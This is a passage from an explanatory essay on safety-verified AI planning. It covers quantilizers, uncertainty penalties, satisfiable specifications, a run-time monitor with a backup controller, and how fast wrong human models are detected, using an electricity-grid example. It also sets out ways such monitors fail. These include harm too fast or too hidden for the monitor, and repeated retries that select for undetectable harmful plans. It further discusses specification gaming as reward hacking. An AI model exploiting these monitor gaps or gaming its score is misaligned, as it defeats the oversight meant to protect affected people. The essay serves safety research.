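In the later discussion of the framework by Dalrymple and colleagues, a critic argued that caution cannot replace understanding. If the world model cannot distinguish safe code from an attack, the system can never run code. A model that can distinguish them probably needs to be nearly as intelligent as the AI it is checking. Similarly, if the human model cannot distinguish an honest explanation from a manipulative one, the verifier must block both or allow both.

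davidad accepts much of this. He thinks that general-purpose chatbots with very advanced abilities would not be safe until researchers solve the more ambitious problem of aligning AI with human values. He adds that world-changing economic growth doesn't require giving people direct access to such systems. In ARIA's first thesis, Dalrymple likewise expects guarantees to be most valuable in businesses where reliability is key, "unlike entertainment, media, advertising, and sales".

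In reply to davidad, Collman doubted that a system could give help its developers had not considered and yet be unable to do harm, since allowing such help seems to allow harm too. A fixed script avoids this problem by giving up the unexpected help. If the grid operator approves sixteen messages, it can test each one on real households before the system uses it. But a vocabulary of a thousand words allows 10³⁰⁰ hundred-word messages, and although most are nonsense, there are still too many sensible ones to test. Sixteen messages are probably enough for a grid's requests, but a system that answers patients' questions has to compose its own replies, and neither side in these discussions proposed a way to certify them.

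## Weaker optimisation and run-time monitoring

Developers should expect their set of human models to leave out some reactions, since a set that included every possible reaction would block every useful plan. An unsafe plan may therefore pass a check against the set. Developers can weaken the search so that the planner is less likely to pick such a plan, and they can monitor the chosen plan in operation and try to stop it before it does harm.

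### Picking at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed a weaker kind of planner called a quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a distribution over actions, weighted, for example, by how likely a person is to take them. For an electricity grid, these could be the plans that the grid's engineers would propose. The quantilizer ranks the plans by score and picks one at random from the best fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the engineers, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary optimizer.

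Let D(plan) be the probability of a plan under the trusted distribution, and Q(plan) its probability under the quantilizer. Plans outside the best fraction have Q = 0. Those inside it share the whole probability between them, so each becomes 1/q times as likely as before. For every plan, therefore,

Q(plan) ≤ D(plan) / q

Multiplying both sides by the harm that each plan does, which is never negative, and adding up gives

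expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under D

A quantilizer that picks from the best tenth of plans does at most 10 times the expected harm of the trusted distribution, and one that picks from the best hundredth does at most 100 times. The bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful or why, so it also covers human reactions missing from every model. Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score. With the best tenth, for example, a rule that picked some plan more than 10 times as often as the trusted distribution does would break the bound if only that plan did harm.

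In the earlier example, 1,009 plans passed, including 9 unsafe ones that passed because of errors in the human model. Suppose the trusted distribution gives all 1,009 the same probability and the unsafe plans are the cheapest.

| The planner picks at random from | Number of plans | Chance of an unsafe plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All passing plans | 1,009 | 0.9% |
| The cheapest half | 505 | 1.8% |
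| The cheapest tenth | 101 | 8.9% |
| The cheapest hundredth | 10 | 90% |
| The cheapest plan only | 1 | 100% |

Picking from the cheapest tenth of plans is far safer than picking the cheapest plan, but an 8.9% chance of an unsafe plan is still high. To keep it below 1%, the planner would have to pick from nearly 90% of the plans and lose most of the benefit of planning. But the risk doesn't grow with the number of candidates. If the planner considered 100 times as many plans in the same proportions, 8.9% of the cheapest tenth would still be unsafe.

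A planner can get nearly the same effect by drawing a few plans from the trusted distribution and keeping the one it rates best. With N draws, it is at most N times as likely to pick any given plan as it would be with a single draw. With ten draws from the 1,009 plans, the chance of an unsafe one is 8.6%.

The strength of the guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If the limit on blackout risk is 1% and q is a tenth, the engineers' own plans must have a risk of at most 0.1%. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 evenings without a blackout, or about 33 winters.

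Repeated use is a more serious problem for plans that involve people. Suppose the engineers send households a request on one evening in ten, at random, and the evenings with a request are the cheapest. A quantilizer that picks from the cheapest tenth every evening will send a request every evening. Ten requests in a row have a probability of 1 in 10 billion under the engineers' habits, but are certain under the quantilizer. If people tire of requests, as in the earlier example, the harm comes from the series rather than any one request, so the bound for a single evening does not cover it. The operator could instead apply the quantilizer to plans for a whole winter. Ten requests in a row would then be at most ten times as likely as under the engineers' habits, but the savings would be much smaller. According to MIRI, Taylor also found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

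Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea on three computer tasks in which the score was a flawed measure of what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forwards but was scored on how far it leaned. An ordinary optimizer learned to lean forward and fall over. The quantilizers, which learned from the best-scoring human demonstrations, beat the optimizer on the designer's real goal in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, the version that used the top 1% was substantially better in the hopping task, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two. The errors were in the score rather than in a model of people, but the mathematics is the same in both cases. Carey notes, however, that a quantilizer trained on a sample of demonstrations only approximates the one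 in the proof.

### Specifications that a plan can fully satisfy

Dalrymple and colleagues want safety specifications that can be satisfied completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure", so they rule out specifications that reward an unlimited quantity. A 1% limit on the risk of a blackout can be satisfied completely, because a plan with a computed risk of 0.5% passes and gains nothing from reaching 0.1%. If the specification required the lowest possible risk, the planner would always have a reason to keep searching. It would tend to choose a plan whose risk the human model understates, because of the optimizer's curse.

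In the grid example, though, the pressure comes from cost. To relieve it too, the operator could set a budget and tell the planner to stop at the first passing plan within that budget. If the planner examines candidates in random order, the chance of an unsafe plan is 0.9% when all 1,009 passing plans are within the budget, and 8.9% when only the cheapest 101 are, the same as for the quantilizer. If only the nine unsafe plans are within the budget, the planner is certain to pick one of them.

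A budget therefore helps only if it is generous and the planner doesn't start with the cheapest plans. An operator under pressure to save money will probably tighten the budget every year until it no longer protects anyone.

### Penalties for leaving the data

Another way to weaken the search is to make unfamiliar plans less attractive. This is common in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form:

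adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × model uncertainty

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers usually measure uncertainty by training several models on the same records and seeing how much they disagree. In the earlier heating example, the two models of households agreed about a one-degree request, but for a five-degree request one predicted that 15% would refuse and the other 35%. The penalty is zero for the small request and 20λ for the large one, so the planner is less likely to choose the request that nobody has tried.

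This works only if the models' predictions differ where they are wrong. If every model in the group represents refusals as rising in a straight line, they all predict 15% for the five-degree request, and the penalty disappears even though the true figure is 35%.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) interprets such penalties as a soft version of planning for the worst case over a set of models. They are soft because a large enough predicted reward can outweigh them. For a safety check, it would make more sense to add the penalty to the computed risk. Plan B, with a computed risk of 0.69%, would then pass the 1% limit only if the penalty was at most 0.31 percentage points.

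Suppose a pessimistic planner has a lower limit on the value of each option and picks the option with the highest limit. The true value of its choice is at least that limit, and so at least the lower limit for the best option. Compared with choosing the best option, the planner therefore loses at most the gap between that option's true value and its lower limit. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) uses this argument to show that a pessimistic planner can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover others badly. But the lower limits have to be correct for every option, including plans unlike any in the records. Credal sets have the same difficulty.

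Pessimism also makes the planner avoid good plans. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) argues against pessimistic penalties because they keep a planner from using correct predictions about situations outside the data. Its method maintains a probability distribution over possible models instead of applying a penalty.

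Unfamiliarity also has no fixed relation to error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) considers policies within some distance of a trusted one. If a known function limits how wrong the score can be at each distance, it also limits how much any of these policies can gain from those errors. But this is only an upper limit, and a policy farther away need not have a larger error. For models of people, the function is hard to find, because a request in new wording may be very close to an old one by any numerical measure and still cause outrage.

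Penalties lack the quantilizer's guarantee too. Carey proves that a system can do unlimited harm if it picks, from a continuous range, the single action with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to demonstrations. A quantilizer chooses at random among many actions, so it can't put all its probability on one that people almost never choose.

### A monitor with a backup controller

All these methods act before the plan starts. Once it is running, a program can compare what happens with what the world model predicted. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest disabling the AI system if the model shows signs of being inaccurate. They add that disabling it can be dangerous, for example if the system is driving a car. The developers therefore need a trustworthy backup controller that can bring the situation to a safe state.

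In ARIA's first thesis, Dalrymple describes a design of this kind, the black-box simplex architecture. It repeats the following steps:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The verifier checks whether, after that action, the backup controller would still be very likely to reach a safe state.
3. If so, the system carries out the action and the main controller proposes the next one.
4. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup controller takes over.

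The proof of safety is by induction. The backup can reach safety at the start, and every approved action leaves it able to do so. If the verifier rejects an action, the backup can therefore still reach safety from the current state. As with the planner, nobody has to understand how the main controller chooses its actions.

Suppose the grid operator installs a battery that can cover the whole shortfall for 30 minutes if households ignore a request. The reserve plant takes 20 minutes to start. The main controller sends the request and proposes to wait five minutes at a time for a response. If nobody responds, the first wait leaves 25 minutes of battery and the second leaves 20, so the verifier approves both. A third would leave 15 minutes, and the battery would run out before the plant started. The verifier therefore rejects the third wait, and the backup controller starts the plant.

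In this case, the operator doesn't need to estimate the response probability. It could be anything from 0 to 1, whereas plan B on its own failed badly when that whole range was allowed. This seems to me the most promising use of a monitor, because it replaces an assumption about people with one about a battery and a power plant. However, the operator has to pay for the battery and keep the plant ready, which uses up part of the saving.

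When the backup is only "very likely" to succeed, small risks add up over many actions, as small errors in a world model do. *ProSh* (2025) addresses this by treating the remaining risk budget as part of the situation, and proves a limit on the expected total cost of any policy restricted in this way.

Operators can also limit how long a certificate lasts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. If people are getting tired of requests, a monthly renewal lets the operator update the human model before its error becomes large. In ARIA's second thesis, Ammann keeps run-time monitoring as an additional layer of defence and envisages certifying the main controller, monitor and backup as a single system.

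### How fast a wrong human model shows up

A monitor that looks for errors in the human model needs time to collect evidence. To calculate how much, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, treat the robot's beliefs as a system that the person's movements control. They compute the shortest and longest times in which some sequence of movements could bring those beliefs to a chosen level.

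In one simulation, a robot in a bookshop expects a person to walk to the door, and updates its confidence in this model after each observation. If the robot starts undecided, it can become 90% sure that the model is wrong in 0.9 to 2.72 seconds at best, depending on where the person starts. These times assume that the person moves in the way that most clearly contradicts the model. The robot would take much longer to detect the error if the person walked towards the door and turned aside at the last moment.

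How soon the robot could detect its mistake depended mostly on the surroundings. In the open space near the door, a person can walk away from the door, but in a cramped corner the only free directions could lead either to the door or somewhere else, so the first few steps reveal little. At the simulated walking speed of 0.6 metres per second, a person covers about 1.6 metres in 2.72 seconds. A robot that passes closer than that may collide with someone before it can detect its mistake. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore advise more caution in confined places.

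A robot that starts out confident in its human model takes even longer to detect that the model is wrong. Suppose each movement it observes is three times as likely if the model is wrong as if it is right. A robot that starts undecided needs two observations to become 90% sure that the model is wrong, but one that starts 90% sure that the model is right needs four.

People's movements can also delay learning. In a separate simulation, Bajcsy and colleagues computed the path that would keep the robot unsure for longest about which of two places a person was walking to, allowing only movements that were reasonably likely for someone going there. The resulting path was a zigzag. The robot's human model was correct and only the destination was unknown, so the result shows how ambiguous behaviour slows learning, not how long a wrong model can go undetected.

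The same calculation can be used to set how long a planner stays cautious. In a driving simulation, an autonomous car had to turn left while an oncoming driver might go straight or turn. The first planner guarded against both possibilities for the whole manoeuvre. The second committed itself after about a third of a second, and the last waited for the maximum time it could take to learn the driver's intention. The table shows averages for trials in which the car's initial belief about the driver was wrong. A negative gap means that the cars overlapped.

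| Planner | Smallest gap between the cars | Distance left to the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guards against both throughout | 0.73 m | 6.88 m |
| Commits early | −1.55 m | 5.13 m |
| Waits for the computed time | 0.54 m | 5.25 m |

The first planner doesn't use an initial belief, so its figures cover all trials. Waiting for the computed time kept nearly all the safety and most of the speed. However, the gaps varied a lot between trials, and the averages alone don't show that every trial was free of collisions. The computed time also assumes that the driver does one of the two things, and that the driver's movements in doing it are not too unlikely.

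A monitor would learn much more slowly from a grid's requests. In the simplified example, where either all households respond or none do, suppose the monitor starts by giving equal weight to response probabilities of 0.95 and 0.80, and the true value is 0.80. It needs about 16 requests on average to reach 90% confidence in 0.80. Plan B has a 2.16% risk of a blackout per request, so the chance of a blackout by then is about 30%. The battery check is better here because it reacts to the first request that households ignore, regardless of how the monitor weights the two values.

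### When the backup comes too late

A monitor is of little use against harm that happens faster than it can respond. Without the battery, a grid that depends on households to respond may black out within seconds if they don't, long before a plant that takes 20 minutes to start can help.

Some harm also can't be undone. The backup can stop the system from sending more messages, but it can't make people forget one they have read. If a request would lead somebody to burn charcoal indoors, the monitor has to reject it before the system sends it. To do that, the monitor has to predict how people will react, so the safety of the message again depends on the human model.

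Other harm never appears in the monitor's data. Electricity meters show that a household has cut its demand, but not that an elderly person is sitting in a freezing room. Repeated use makes this worse, because operators who treat each alarm as a reason to try another plan are selecting for plans whose harm the monitor can't detect. Suppose the monitor would detect the harm from eight of the nine unsafe plans in the earlier example. Each time it stops one, the operator asks the planner for the next cheapest. After eight interruptions the planner proposes the ninth, which the monitor never stops.

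Finally, the backup may depend on people too. A car that stops in its lane relies on the drivers behind it to brake, and one that hands control back to its passenger relies on the passenger being awake. The reserve plant needs staff who come to work on a winter evening. Dalrymple and colleagues sensibly propose a smaller specification for the backup and a world model with weaker assumptions, but weaker assumptions about people still have to be true. For instance, the battery covers the shortfall if every household ignores the request. But if a rumour of a coming blackout makes them all turn their heating up, demand exceeds anything the check allowed for, and the battery runs out before the plant has started.
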